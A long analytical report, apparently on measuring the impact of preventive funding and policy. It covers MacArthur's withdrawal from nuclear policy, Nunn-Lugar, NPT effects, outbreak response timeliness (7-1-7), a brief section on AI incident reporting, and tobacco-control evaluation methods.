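MacArthur's departure also worked against the capstone's aims. A few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

Some organisations coped better than others. In *‘A big blow’*, a letter to supporters, Tierney (2021) wrote "with considerable urgency" that his Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation would lose $335,000 a year. He later told Inside Philanthropy that the centre was very stable and would adjust. Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the withdrawal disruptive but was grateful for three years' notice. The capstone evaluators found that a couple of grantees thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis, a couple were confident,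 and most were anxious but hopeful.

### Was leaving the right conclusion?

MacArthur arguably behaved as a funder should. It set goals with dates, paid outsiders to check them, published the unwelcome findings and acted on them. Many funders of preventive work could avoid that test for decades by pointing out that no disaster has happened. The evaluators also found limits that more money might not overcome. Grantees did well when a government was already considering a decision, but they could not consistently create such openings or stop them from closing. They rarely had direct access to the political leaders who make the final decisions.

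But line of sight is a forecast of whether a programme will reach its goal, and a funder also needs to know how much difference the programme makes. Suppose the regime had a 5% chance of being stable by 2025 without the grants and a 15% chance with them. There would be no clear line of sight, although the grants had tripled the chance of success. If the chance had been 80% with or without the grants, the line of sight would have been excellent, although the grants had made no difference to the chance of success. This kind of test is especially likely to undervalue palliative work, which can fully achieve its aim while the wider situation gets worse.

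By 2020 much of the programme was protective. Gienapp and colleagues divided it into ten components and classed only four as transformative. The other six aimed to prevent or slow a decline, or to keep things as they were. They warned that success in this protective work was unlikely to be enough to reach the long-term goals. To repair the strategy, they recommended that MacArthur clarify what a stable regime was, how much damage it could endure, and when protective work was supposed to give way to transformation. The evaluation had not assessed the wider nuclear field or the general value of the grantees' work, so it could not show that the field was a poor place to spend money.

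MacArthur's timing was awkward too. Since 2017 it had been funding work to hold the regime together until the politics improved, and it announced its exit a month after Joe Biden became president. The evaluators had warned that his election would not undo the damage or remove the tension with Russia, so waiting might have achieved little. Still, a foundation that funds work while it waits for an opportunity should have a way to judge whether the opportunity has come.

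Critics in the field objected mainly to the deadline. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Inside Philanthropy that people had been trying to end the production of weapons material since the 1960s, and that expecting a breakthrough in five to ten years could be unrealistic. He is probably right, but this is also an argument against having chosen that goal at all. John Tierney pointed out that the number of weapons had fallen from over 70,000 to under 15,000 since the Reagan administration. That is an achievement for arms control, but it doesn't show what the grants of 2014 to 2020 added.

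The evaluation gave MacArthur a good reason to abandon its target dates and redesign the programme, but a much weaker reason to leave nuclear policy. To decide whether to leave, the foundation needed to compare what its next $10 million would do in nuclear policy with what it would do elsewhere, allowing for the harm to a small field of losing its largest funder. It may have made this comparison privately, but the reasons it published are mostly about whether it could see a path to its goals.

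The comparison would have been very uncertain. If a nuclear disaster would cost a trillion dollars, a $100 million programme pays for itself if it lowers the probability of a disaster by one in ten thousand. No evaluator could detect a change that small. Anyone seeking money for a useless programme could make the same calculation, so a funder would still need evidence from the earlier steps.

### The grants before Nunn-Lugar

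Earlier nuclear grants give funders the best reason to be patient. In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War. Carnegie Corporation (2012) describes grants for research on arms control and for links between American and Soviet experts. MacArthur funded similar work, including a $5 million grant in 1989 to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

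The opportunity came in 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, reconstructed the events from histories, foundation reports and participants' memories. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Representative Les Aspin proposed using defence money to give the Soviets humanitarian aid and help them dispose of weapons. They withdrew the plan in mid-November for lack of support. Six days later, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought a group of grantees to meet Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican. One of them, Ashton Carter of Harvard, presented a study of how control over the Soviet arsenal could break down. Carter stayed behind to draft a bill with the senators' staff, and two days later he repeated the briefing to 16 senators.

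The Senate voted 86 to 8 for the new plan before the end of the month, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December. It provided $500 million according to Soskis's sources, or $400 million according to the MacArthur Foundation. By 2009 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles, among much else.

Some of Soskis's sources treat the failed plan as a kind of scientific control, because Congress rejected similar provisions before the briefing and accepted them after it. It is a poor control because other things changed in the same few weeks. Lugar's support made the effort bipartisan, and the new version presented the money as an investment in American security instead of foreign aid. Soviet officials and analysts had also come to Washington to ask for help, although at least one of them had briefed senators before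 the first plan failed. The senators' staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter arrived.

Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed something similar without the research, but almost certainly not as fast, and that the delay could have been dangerous in a collapsing nuclear state. The foundations also helped in a way that few people could have planned, because two of the experts they had supported later ran the policy from inside government. William Perry became defence secretary, and Carter became an assistant secretary responsible for the programme.

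An evaluator who had visited Carnegie's grantees in 1988 would have found studies, meetings and good relations between experts, much as ORS Impact did in 2020. The evaluator could not have seen how this work would lead to the dismantling of thousands of Soviet warheads, because nobody could have counted on the Soviet collapse that made it possible. The law came eight years after Carnegie's programme began, and most of the law's results came even later.

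Even so, Nunn-Lugar is famous because it worked, and looking only at successes is as misleading for research grants as for campaigns. Other foundations may have paid for equally good research on crises that never came, or on proposals that no senator wanted. One success shows that a lack of visible results after five years doesn't prove failure, but it doesn't show that MacArthur's grants would have led to a similar success.

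### Do treaties restrain states, or do willing states sign?

MacArthur's theory also assumed that a strong regime makes countries less likely to build nuclear weapons. Researchers can test part of this assumption because countries joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) at different times and some never joined. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections.

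Members of the treaty pursue nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but that could be true even if the treaty had no effect. Suppose countries with no interest in the bomb, each with a 1% annual chance of pursuing it, signed the treaty, and countries with a 7% chance stayed out. The treaty would appear to cut the risk by six-sevenths. This is a selection effect, the same problem as with the senators who chose to host a fellow. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes more complicated cases. Some governments want the bomb but join under pressure from allies. Others join sincerely, but a later leader regrets it and finds leaving too conspicuous. The treaty could restrain both kinds of country, but in the data they look the same as countries that never wanted a bomb.

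Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked NPT membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with selection directly. They used data on each country in each year to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then matched members with non-members that were similar on this estimate and on other characteristics, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. If the estimate captures how much a country wanted nuclear weapons, the countries in each pair wanted them about equally to begin with, and any remaining difference is more likely to come from the treaty.

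The estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. If those probabilities held for ten years, about 50% of non-members and 11% of members would pursue nuclear weapons.

Matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it, so two countries that look alike on paper may have quite different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledged this and calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS accepts the study as the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that the question may be impossible to settle with this kind of data. Researchers also have few cases of proliferation to study and are often unsure when a secret programme began, so reclassifying a handful of events can change a result.

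On balance the treaty probably does restrain some states, though nobody knows precisely how much. This gives some support to MacArthur's decision to protect the regime, and Gienapp and colleagues thought that grantees had their best chance of influence in sustaining the NPT. But Fuhrmann and Lupu compared countries inside the treaty with countries outside it, whereas the grantees were trying to sustain a treaty that nearly every country had already joined, while relations between its two largest nuclear powers deteriorated. The comparison doesn't show how much protection a treaty loses under those conditions.

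## How does pandemic preparedness measure outbreaks that did not spread?

Every epidemic starts as an outbreak, and many outbreaks go no further. Evaluators of pandemic preparedness can study these smaller events, which MacArthur's evaluators could not do because there had been no small nuclear wars. The world had more than 12,000 outbreaks of infectious disease between 1980 and 2013, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *Epidemics That Didn't Happen*. With so many cases, researchers can measure how quickly officials reacted to an outbreak and see what happened next.

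Resolve to Save Lives is a global health organisation led by Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its series *Epidemics That Didn't Happen* presents case studies of outbreaks that countries contained or limited, with editions in 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026.

### Ebola in Lagos

Resolve to Save Lives opened the 2021 edition with Nigeria. On 20 July 2014 a man with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of 21 million people. *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014) reports that he told doctors he had not been exposed to Ebola, and that they first treated him for malaria. When the treatment failed, they isolated him, tested his blood and alerted the authorities. By then he had potentially exposed 72 people. Three days after he landed, the government set up an emergency centre to run the response. More than 150 contact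 tracers followed 894 people and made about 18,500 visits to check them for symptoms. Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths.

Ebola might have died out in Lagos anyway, since a patient may infect nobody. In the standard model, the probability q that a single case leads to no lasting outbreak solves q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k). R is the average number of people each patient infects, and k is small if a few patients cause most of the infections. *The 2014 Ebola virus disease outbreak in Pujehun, Sierra Leone* estimated R at 2.24 for one district without interventions. *Estimates of Outbreak Risk from New Introductions of Ebola* tried values of 10, 1 and 0.1 for k, because estimates ranged widely. With R at 2.24 and those values of k, the probability that a single case leads to no lasting outbreak is 19%, 45% and 87.5% respectively.

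A country that contains one imported case may not have prevented an epidemic. Lagos was different because the virus had already spread there. If ten people were carrying it, all ten chains of infection would have had to die out for the outbreak to end on its own. The probability of that is 26% if k is 0.1 and about 0.03% if k is 1, assuming that the chains were independent and that Ebola spread in Lagos as it did in Pujehun. Something probably did stop an epidemic, but these probabilities don't show what it was.

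There is good evidence that earlier investment helped. Nigeria had built an emergency centre for polio in 2012, and the centre's deputy manager took charge of the Ebola response and brought staff along. Shuaib and colleagues consider the success "likely directly attributable" to this system and the country's public health institutions. However, several of them worked for the bodies that ran the response, and they also report serious failures. Money arrived late, and too few health workers were willing to staff an isolation ward. One infected man flew to Port Harcourt and back, which started a second cluster. The team contacted the other passengers only after the 21 days in which they could have fallen ill, and it was lucky that none had.

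Nigeria was lucky in other ways too. Africa Is Country's *How Nigeria defeated Ebola* (2017) mentions that the Lagos laboratory had recently received Ebola test kits from colleagues in Germany, and that the head of the national disease control centre was already about to fly to Lagos for a meeting about Ebola. WHO's *Successful Ebola responses in Nigeria, Senegal and Mali* (2015) adds another explanation, that all three countries were on high alert after watching the disaster in their region. An evaluator who credited only the polio centre would still have to explain why Senegal and Mali succeeded.

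### The 2026 edition

The newest edition covers six examples. Resolve to Save Lives reports that Gabon stopped mpox at two confirmed cases, South Sudan stopped cholera at six, and Thailand found only ten cases from a cholera outbreak on its border with Myanmar. The Caribbean example is a surveillance system for the Cricket World Cup. In El Salvador, officials screened workers returning from countries with malaria and found 113 cases, none of which spread.

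Individually, the smallest outbreaks are weak evidence that a response worked, because they are the most likely to have ended without help. This is unfair to good responders, because the faster they act, the fewer cases there are to show that an epidemic was coming. El Salvador provides stronger evidence, since malaria could have spread there on 113 occasions, although an evaluator would still need to know how easily local mosquitoes could have transmitted it.

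The sixth case is an Ebola outbreak in Uganda in 2025. Resolve to Save Lives' *How Uganda improved its Ebola response in just three years* compares it with a 2022 outbreak, which took 46 days to detect and led to 142 confirmed cases and 55 deaths. The 2025 outbreak took ten days to detect, and four people died. Frieden attributes the improvement to speed in *Epidemics Aren't Inevitable. We Can Prevent and Stop Them*.

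Uganda retrained health workers and sped up its laboratories between the two outbreaks. But the first known patient in 2025 was a nurse at a national referral hospital in the capital, where a diagnosis was more likely. In 2022, according to *The geography of waiting*, 26 of 43 early patients had first gone to private clinics with poor links to the surveillance system. The outbreaks began so differently that comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from better preparation.

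Resolve to Save Lives lists only successes in all four editions. In its 2021 disclaimer, it says that it chose cases to illustrate effective programmes and isn't suggesting that the same countries will do as well next time. This caution was wise, because Vietnam, which it praised in that edition for controlling COVID-19, had a large wave later that year. Readers also can't learn from a list of successes how often the same methods fail. If 80% of contained outbreaks and 80% of those that spread had a fast response, speed would make no difference, but readers who saw only the contained outbreaks couldn't tell.

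In May 2026 the Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no licensed vaccine, appeared in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Containment failed in the DRC, so its outbreak can be compared with Uganda's. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) counts 20 confirmed cases in Uganda by July, 15 of them imported. Uganda's outbreak ended in August, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown* (2026). The DRC had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

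Speed was only one of many differences between Uganda and the DRC, although Frieden wrote that the gap between successes like Uganda's and the disaster in the DRC "is a choice". *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) describes insecurity, displacement and deep mistrust in the affected Congolese provinces, where treatment tents were set on fire with patients in care. Uganda also had informal warning of suspected cases across the border.

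### The 7-1-7 target

Resolve to Save Lives and WHO developed a target that sets the same time limits for every outbreak, whether or not it spreads. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the public health authorities within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within seven days of notification. These actions include starting an investigation, confirming the disease in a laboratory and informing the public.

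Officials score an outbreak using four dates. Emergence is the day the first known patient developed symptoms if the disease is not normally present, or the day cases rose above a set level if it is always present. Detection is the day anyone first recorded the event, and notification is the day a responsible authority heard of it. The fourth date is the day the last applicable response action was completed. An outbreak meets the full target only if all three intervals between consecutive dates are short enough.

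*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) scored 41 events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

| Type of event | Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Response in time | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 11 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
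| Respiratory diseases | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Food- or waterborne diseases | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Diseases spread by insects and similar carriers | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Other | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 41 | 22 (54%) | 29 (71%) | 20 (49%) | 11 (27%) |

A government can use such results without knowing whether it prevented an epidemic. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease, so training them is an obvious remedy. Slow funding often delayed the response. Bochner and colleagues cite an earlier study from Nigeria, where a fast emergency fund cut the median response time from six days to two.

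The percentages are less reliable than the diagnosis. Countries chose which events to score, and officials assessed their own work. If the date of a response action was missing, the researchers used the latest date they had, which can only make a response look faster. Missing dates are common. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* could calculate detection times for only 62% of 296 outbreaks, and *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* found complete records for 82 of 129 in Uganda. Officials in a chaotic outbreak may well keep the worst records, so the missing data probably make the results look better than they should.

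7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) summarises five newer, larger studies, covering 1,680 outbreaks in total. No country met the target every time. Zambia met it in full for 60% of cholera outbreaks, compared with 33% for mpox and unfamiliar hazards. Thailand had 1,415 of the outbreaks, so an overall average would mostly reflect its results.

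Researchers comparing two studies also need to check that both measure detection time between the same events. Uganda met all three targets in 2026, with detection in six days, counted from the day the first infected person crossed the border. Akem and Oben calculated 20 days for the DRC, counted from the first known patient's symptoms to a positive laboratory test. Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, found that 40% of 83 African outbreaks in 2024 met a three-day limit for detection, but they stopped counting when the first patient reached a health facility. According to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, the target is now part of WHO's work programme and the results framework of the Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness. Officials who want to impress a funder therefore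 have a reason to choose a late starting date.

### Does speed reduce harm?

Resolve to Save Lives' *Association between timeliness of detection, notification and response* (2025) covers 84 outbreaks in Uganda. Of the 7-1-7 target's three parts, only timely detection had the expected relationship with harm, as late detection was associated with more cases, more deaths and longer outbreaks. Late notification was associated with fewer cases and deaths, probably because officials report a large outbreak sooner. The time to the initial response had no significant association with the outcome. These results support a weaker claim than the headline of an article by one of the organisation's senior vice presidents, *7-1-7 Target Proven to Prevent Outbreaks Before They Spread*.

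Even the link between earlier detection and smaller outbreaks may be only partly causal. Outbreaks that die out unnoticed never enter the records. An outbreak detected after 60 days must have left traces that could still be found, so it is likely to be larger than average even if earlier detection would have changed nothing. Remoteness and poor clinics may also cause both late detection and more deaths.

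Evidence beyond this study also supports acting quickly. An outbreak that doubles every week grows sixteenfold during a four-week delay. Modelling by the Burnet Institute suggests that starting vaccination within 15 days could prevent up to 80% of the cases in a cholera outbreak. Faster detection therefore very likely saves lives, but nobody has shown how many lives a country saves by meeting the 7-1-7 target.

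### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Older measures score a country's capacities instead of how fast it acts. In a Joint External Evaluation, which WHO organises for countries that volunteer, outside experts and national officials rate capacities such as laboratory testing on a scale of 1 to 5. The second edition of the evaluation tool has 49 indicators. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University with the Economist Intelligence Unit, scores 195 countries from public information.

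A country with a low preparedness score can still stop an outbreak. Daily Trust, a Nigerian newspaper, reports that a 2017 Joint External Evaluation scored Nigeria's preparedness at 39% and found the country not ready to stop epidemics, three years after it had stopped Ebola. One possible reason is that the evaluation leaves out some factors that affect a response. Bochner and colleagues listed 291 things that had helped or delayed the responses they studied, and 40 of them, including armed conflict and the public's trust in the health system, matched no indicator in the evaluation.

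COVID-19 tested these scores on the kind of event they were meant for. The United States ranked first in the 2019 index, then had one of the highest death rates among rich countries. *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken et al., 2020) found that countries with higher scores had reported more COVID-19 cases and deaths.

Reported deaths are a poor basis for comparing countries with high and low preparedness scores, because a well-prepared country is better at counting deaths. Suppose a country with a high score loses 2,000 people per million and records 90% of the deaths, while a country with a low score loses 3,000 per million and records 20%. The official figures would be 1,800 and 600, so the country with fewer deaths would appear to have had three times as many. Age also makes high-scoring countries look worse, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people and these countries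 tend to have older populations.

Two later studies tried to correct for these problems and reached different answers. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, used estimates of true infections in 177 countries and adjusted fatality rates for age and other factors. They found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either outcome, but greater trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) instead used excess deaths (deaths above the number predicted from earlier years), adjusted for each country's age structure, and found that countries with higher index scores did better. Some of these researchers had helped to produce the index.

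The second result is encouraging for people who build laboratories and train epidemiologists, but it doesn't prove that those investments saved lives. Rich countries have higher scores, and they also have better hospitals and more people who can work from home. Excess deaths are estimates in countries that don't register every death. The scores also don't measure whether leaders will use the capacity they have. Resolve to Save Lives concluded in 2021 that timely policies, good communication and the quality of governance had been decisive. A funder could reasonably use a low score to identify where a country lacks a laboratory, but not to predict how the country will do in the next pandemic.

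### Exercises and after-action reviews

Simulation exercises test whether people would be able to use a capacity in an emergency. Officials may talk through an invented outbreak, or staff may move real samples and equipment. Timing an exercise lets evaluators measure response speed even in a year without an emergency. For example, WHO expects an emergency operations centre to be fully active within 120 minutes of detecting an event, and a drill can check that at any time.

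The most convincing exercises are unannounced. Foote, Styles and Quinn (2017) describe drills in which actors walked into New York emergency departments pretending to have the symptoms and travel history of measles or MERS, another dangerous infection. In 95 drills at 49 hospitals, staff masked and isolated the patient 78% of the time. These drills test the step that was slow in Lagos, where doctors at first suspected malaria.

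Exercises are limited by the scenario that planners choose. Britain's 2016 exercise, Cygnus, rehearsed an influenza pandemic, but the next pandemic was caused by a coronavirus. The exercise still showed that the country's plans were inadequate for a severe pandemic, but the government had not carried out many of the recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. An evaluator should therefore count the problems that officials fixed after an exercise, not the exercises they held.

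After-action reviews do the same with real events, and officials can hold a review while the response is under way. Kayiwa and colleagues brought together 74 people for two days for such a review in Uganda in July 2026. Nine groups reconstructed the timeline, listed what had helped or delayed them and proposed remedies. They learned that health workers trained to expect bleeding had missed patients who had only fever and stomach symptoms, which a national score would be unlikely to reveal.

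The people who ran the response also reviewed it, so they may have judged themselves and their superiors too kindly. The review took place in the eighth week, although WHO recommends the first or second. Several of the problems it found, such as poor data-sharing across the border, had come up in earlier Ugandan reviews.

### What AI policy has and lacks

Public health can measure outbreaks that did not spread, because outbreaks are frequent, laboratories can confirm what caused them, and officials have roughly agreed when to start and stop timing them. A small outbreak is also a fair model of a large one, since the same virus causes both.

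AI policy has some of the information needed for similar measurements, because companies disclose some incidents, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. State laws also set reporting deadlines. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life, while New York's law allows 72 hours. But these deadlines run from discovery, so they can't be used to measure how long an incident went unnoticed, which is the interval with the best evidence behind it in public health.

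There is also no shared definition of an AI incident, and SB 53 mostly covers incidents that cause actual harm. A health system that recorded only outbreaks with deaths would have no record of Gabon's two cases of mpox. The reports that SB 53 requires are not public, so outside researchers can't do what Bochner and colleagues did.

The hardest condition to meet is that small events resemble the large one. Epidemiologists understand how two cases of mpox can become 2,000, but there is no such model for AI incidents. A state could respond quickly to a hundred minor AI incidents and still be unready for a different kind of failure.

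Exercises do not require any of these conditions. California's emergency office could plant a simulated incident at a developer that had agreed to take part, without telling the staff on duty. It could then measure how long the staff took to notice the incident, how long the report took to reach the state, and how long the state took to act.

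## Why could tobacco policy measure the deaths it prevented?

Smoking causes about 480,000 deaths a year in the United States, according to *Surveillance for Cancers Associated with Tobacco Use*, so evaluators of tobacco policy don't have to wait for a rare event. They still can't name anyone a policy saved, because nobody knows which former smokers would otherwise have died early. But they can estimate how many deaths a law prevented, because governments count cigarettes to tax them and researchers know a lot about how many people cigarettes kill.

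### From a tax to a death

Advocates persuade a government to pass a law. The law makes cigarettes more expensive or bans smoking in some places, people smoke less, and fewer of them fall ill. Researchers have separate data for every step after the first.

Tax records and shop prices show how a law changed the price of tobacco, and sales figures show how smokers responded. Forrest, Taylor and Dossoumon (2019), in *Why Governments Must Prioritise Sustained Tobacco Control Investment*, estimate that a 10% price rise cuts consumption by 4% in rich countries and 5% elsewhere. To measure how smoking affects health, researchers compare smokers with non-smokers over many years, which they can do whatever the local laws are. By 1964, the US Surgeon General had enough of this evidence to classify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking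 due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, put the toll in rich countries at about one death for every million cigarettes smoked.

Suppose a rich country sells 100 billion cigarettes a year and a tax raises the price by 10%. If sales fall by 4% and every million cigarettes cause one death, the tax prevents about 4,000 deaths for each year the lower sales last, although many of those deaths would have come decades later. The uncertainties in the two estimates multiply. If sales could fall by 3% to 5%, and every million cigarettes could cause 0.8 to 1.2 deaths, the result ranges from 2,400 to 6,000 deaths, which is wide but still useful to a government deciding on a tax.

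No such figure exists for the first step. To find out whether advocates caused the tax, an evaluator has to trace how the decision was made, as with any other campaign.

### A California without Proposition 99

In November 1988 Californians voted for Proposition 99, which raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989. The money paid for health programmes and anti-smoking education, including a media campaign. Local governments went on to pass about 140 laws requiring smoke-free restaurants by 2000. Cigarette sales fell sharply, but they had already been falling before the vote, and faster than in other states. So neither California's earlier sales nor sales in other states were a good guide to what would have happened without Proposition 99.

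Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, solved this with a synthetic control, weighting other states so that their average closely resembled California before the policy began. They built it as follows:

1. **Choose the comparison states.** They left out four states with large tobacco programmes of their own, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, and the District of Columbia. That left 38.
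2. **Choose what to match.** They used cigarette prices, income, the share of people aged 15 to 24, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988.
3. **Find the weights.** A computer looked for the weights that brought the average closest to California before 1989. No weight could be negative, and they had to add up to one. The result was 33.4% Utah, 23.4% Nevada, 19.9% Montana, 16.4% Colorado and 6.9% Connecticut, with nothing from the other 33 states.
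4. **Check the match.** In 1988 California sold 90.1 packs per person and the synthetic California 91.6. The average for all 38 states was 114.2.
5. **Subtract.** In each year after 1988, the estimated effect is California's sales minus the same weighted average of sales in the five states.

By 2000, annual cigarette sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic California. From 1989 to 2000, they were lower by an average of almost 20 packs, or about 25%.

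A gap like this could be due to chance, because no weighted average predicts a state perfectly. So Abadie and colleagues ran placebo tests. For each of the 38 other states, they pretended the state had passed Proposition 99, built a synthetic version of the state, and measured the gap after 1988. Some states are impossible to match. New Hampshire, for example, sold more cigarettes per person than any other comparison state in every year before 1989, so every weighted average of the others is too low. To allow for this, they divided each state's average squared gap after 1988 by its average squared gap before. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states. If the law had no effect and every state was equally likely to have the highest ratio, the probability of it being California would be 1 in 39, or 2.6%.

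California's voters chose the tax, though, and if they were turning against smoking at the time, that could explain both the vote and some of the fall in sales. The close match over the previous 19 years makes this less likely, but it can't rule out a change in attitudes that began when the law did.

The method also requires that California's law did not affect sales in the comparison states. If anti-smoking attitudes spread from California to Utah, or tobacco companies moved their advertising money from Nevada to California, sales in the comparison states would fall and the estimate would be too low. Smuggling into California would make the estimate too high, because the figures include only taxed packs, but Abadie and colleagues thought that only massive smuggling could explain their result.

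The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on which states California is compared with. An earlier study estimated a fall of about 14 packs by 1997, while Abadie and colleagues estimated 24 for the same year. Part of the difference is probably that the earlier researchers compared California with the rest of the country, including states such as Massachusetts that had copied its programme. Neither estimate separates the effect of the tax from the effects of the media campaign and the local smoking bans, or shows whose work won the 1988 vote.

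### Scoring the states

Through the American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST), the National Cancer Institute, a federal agency, funded 17 states from 1991 to 1999 to promote smoke-free workplaces and higher cigarette prices, counter tobacco advertising and limit access to tobacco. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* describes the evaluation of ASSIST as perhaps the most detailed attempt to relate state tobacco policymaking to its results.

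A simple comparison of the 17 ASSIST states with the others would have been misleading. According to the National Academies, every state had some money for tobacco control by the mid-1990s, either from ASSIST or from another federal programme, and some had private money as well. If ASSIST cut smoking by three percentage points and the smaller programmes elsewhere cut it by two, the comparison would show an effect of only one point.

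The evaluators therefore also scored every state on its resources for tobacco control, the capacity of its organisations and the efforts they made. Researchers could use this score, the Strength of Tobacco Control Index, to test whether states that did more had larger falls in smoking, whoever paid for the work. *Changes in smoking prevalence among U.S. adults by state and region* reports that states with stronger policies and programmes had larger falls in cigarette consumption and, to a lesser extent, in the share of adults who smoked. The difference between those two results matters because quitting protects health more than cutting down does.

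The score deals with mixed funding by relating smoking to a state's total effort, so it can't isolate what the National Cancer Institute's money added. Public opinion may also be part of the reason a state's effort is strong. Where few people smoke and many dislike smoking, legislators can pass a smoking ban more easily, and smoking may be falling faster even without the ban.

Washington, one of the 17 ASSIST states, illustrates why effort is more informative than membership. *Effective Tobacco Control in Washington State* gives yearly figures. From 1991 to 2000, the state's programmes had no more than 20 cents per resident a year. Adult smoking was 22.5% in 1990 and 22.4% in 1999, while the national rate fell from 25.5% to 23.5%. Funding rose to $2.51 per resident in 2001 and $4.81 in 2005. Between those years, smoking fell from 22.5% to 17.6% in Washington and from 22.7% to 20.9% nationally.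 Taxes and new laws may have contributed, and this is only one state, but an evaluator who recorded only that Washington had joined ASSIST would have missed the funding increase that seems to have mattered.

### A foundation's share

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health foundation, began campaigning against tobacco in 1991. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco* says the foundation spent more than $700 million on the campaign and credits it with hastening smoking bans, advertising restrictions and other legal changes.

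The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's own retrospective, *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011), is more careful. The foundation hired the Center for Public Program Evaluation in 2009 to assess its tobacco work independently. The retrospective explains that it was impossible to assign a fair share of the results to the foundation or to any other leading funder or advocate, so the analysis covers what they did together.

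Measuring the joint result was still possible. Chaloupka (2011), a companion report, estimated the effect of smoke-free laws and of price rises, which came from taxes and a 1998 legal settlement between the states and the tobacco companies. It estimated that these changes had reduced the number of smokers by about 5.3 million and prevented about 60,000 deaths by 2010, and that they would prevent 2.1 million deaths by 2063. Less than 3% of the total deaths prevented therefore came in the first 17 years of the 70-year estimate. The rest is a forecast based on how many people smoke. Frank Chaloupka was not a disinterested party, since *RWJF and Tobacco Policy Research* (Chaloupka, 2009) lists work funded by the foundation from 1993 onwards.

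An estimate of the total deaths prevented can help a funder even when many others contributed. If the foundation was responsible for 1% of the 2.1 million deaths prevented, it spent about $33,000 per death, which is very cheap. If its share was 0.1%, the cost was about $330,000, which many governments would still pay. These shares are guesses, and some legislators raised tobacco taxes for the revenue. But the foundation can still calculate how small its share would have to be for the money to have been wasted. MacArthur could not do this for its nuclear grants because nobody had estimated how much the whole field had reduced the risk.

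### How modellers build a world without tobacco control

To estimate how many deaths tobacco control prevented, modellers need to know how many people would have smoked without it. SimSmoke, a simulation model developed by the economist David Levy, divides a population by age, sex and smoking status. In each simulated year, some people start smoking, some quit, some relapse and some die. The modeller runs the simulation once with the policies a country adopted and once with policies frozen at their starting level. The difference in deaths between the two runs is the estimated number the policies prevented.

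Modellers who estimate the deaths prevented by tobacco policy take each policy's effect on smoking from earlier studies, so their models can't test whether a tax works. If those studies overstated the effect, the estimate of deaths prevented will also be too high. Modellers can check the simulation with the policies in place against surveys of how many people smoke, but no survey can measure how many would have smoked without the policies.

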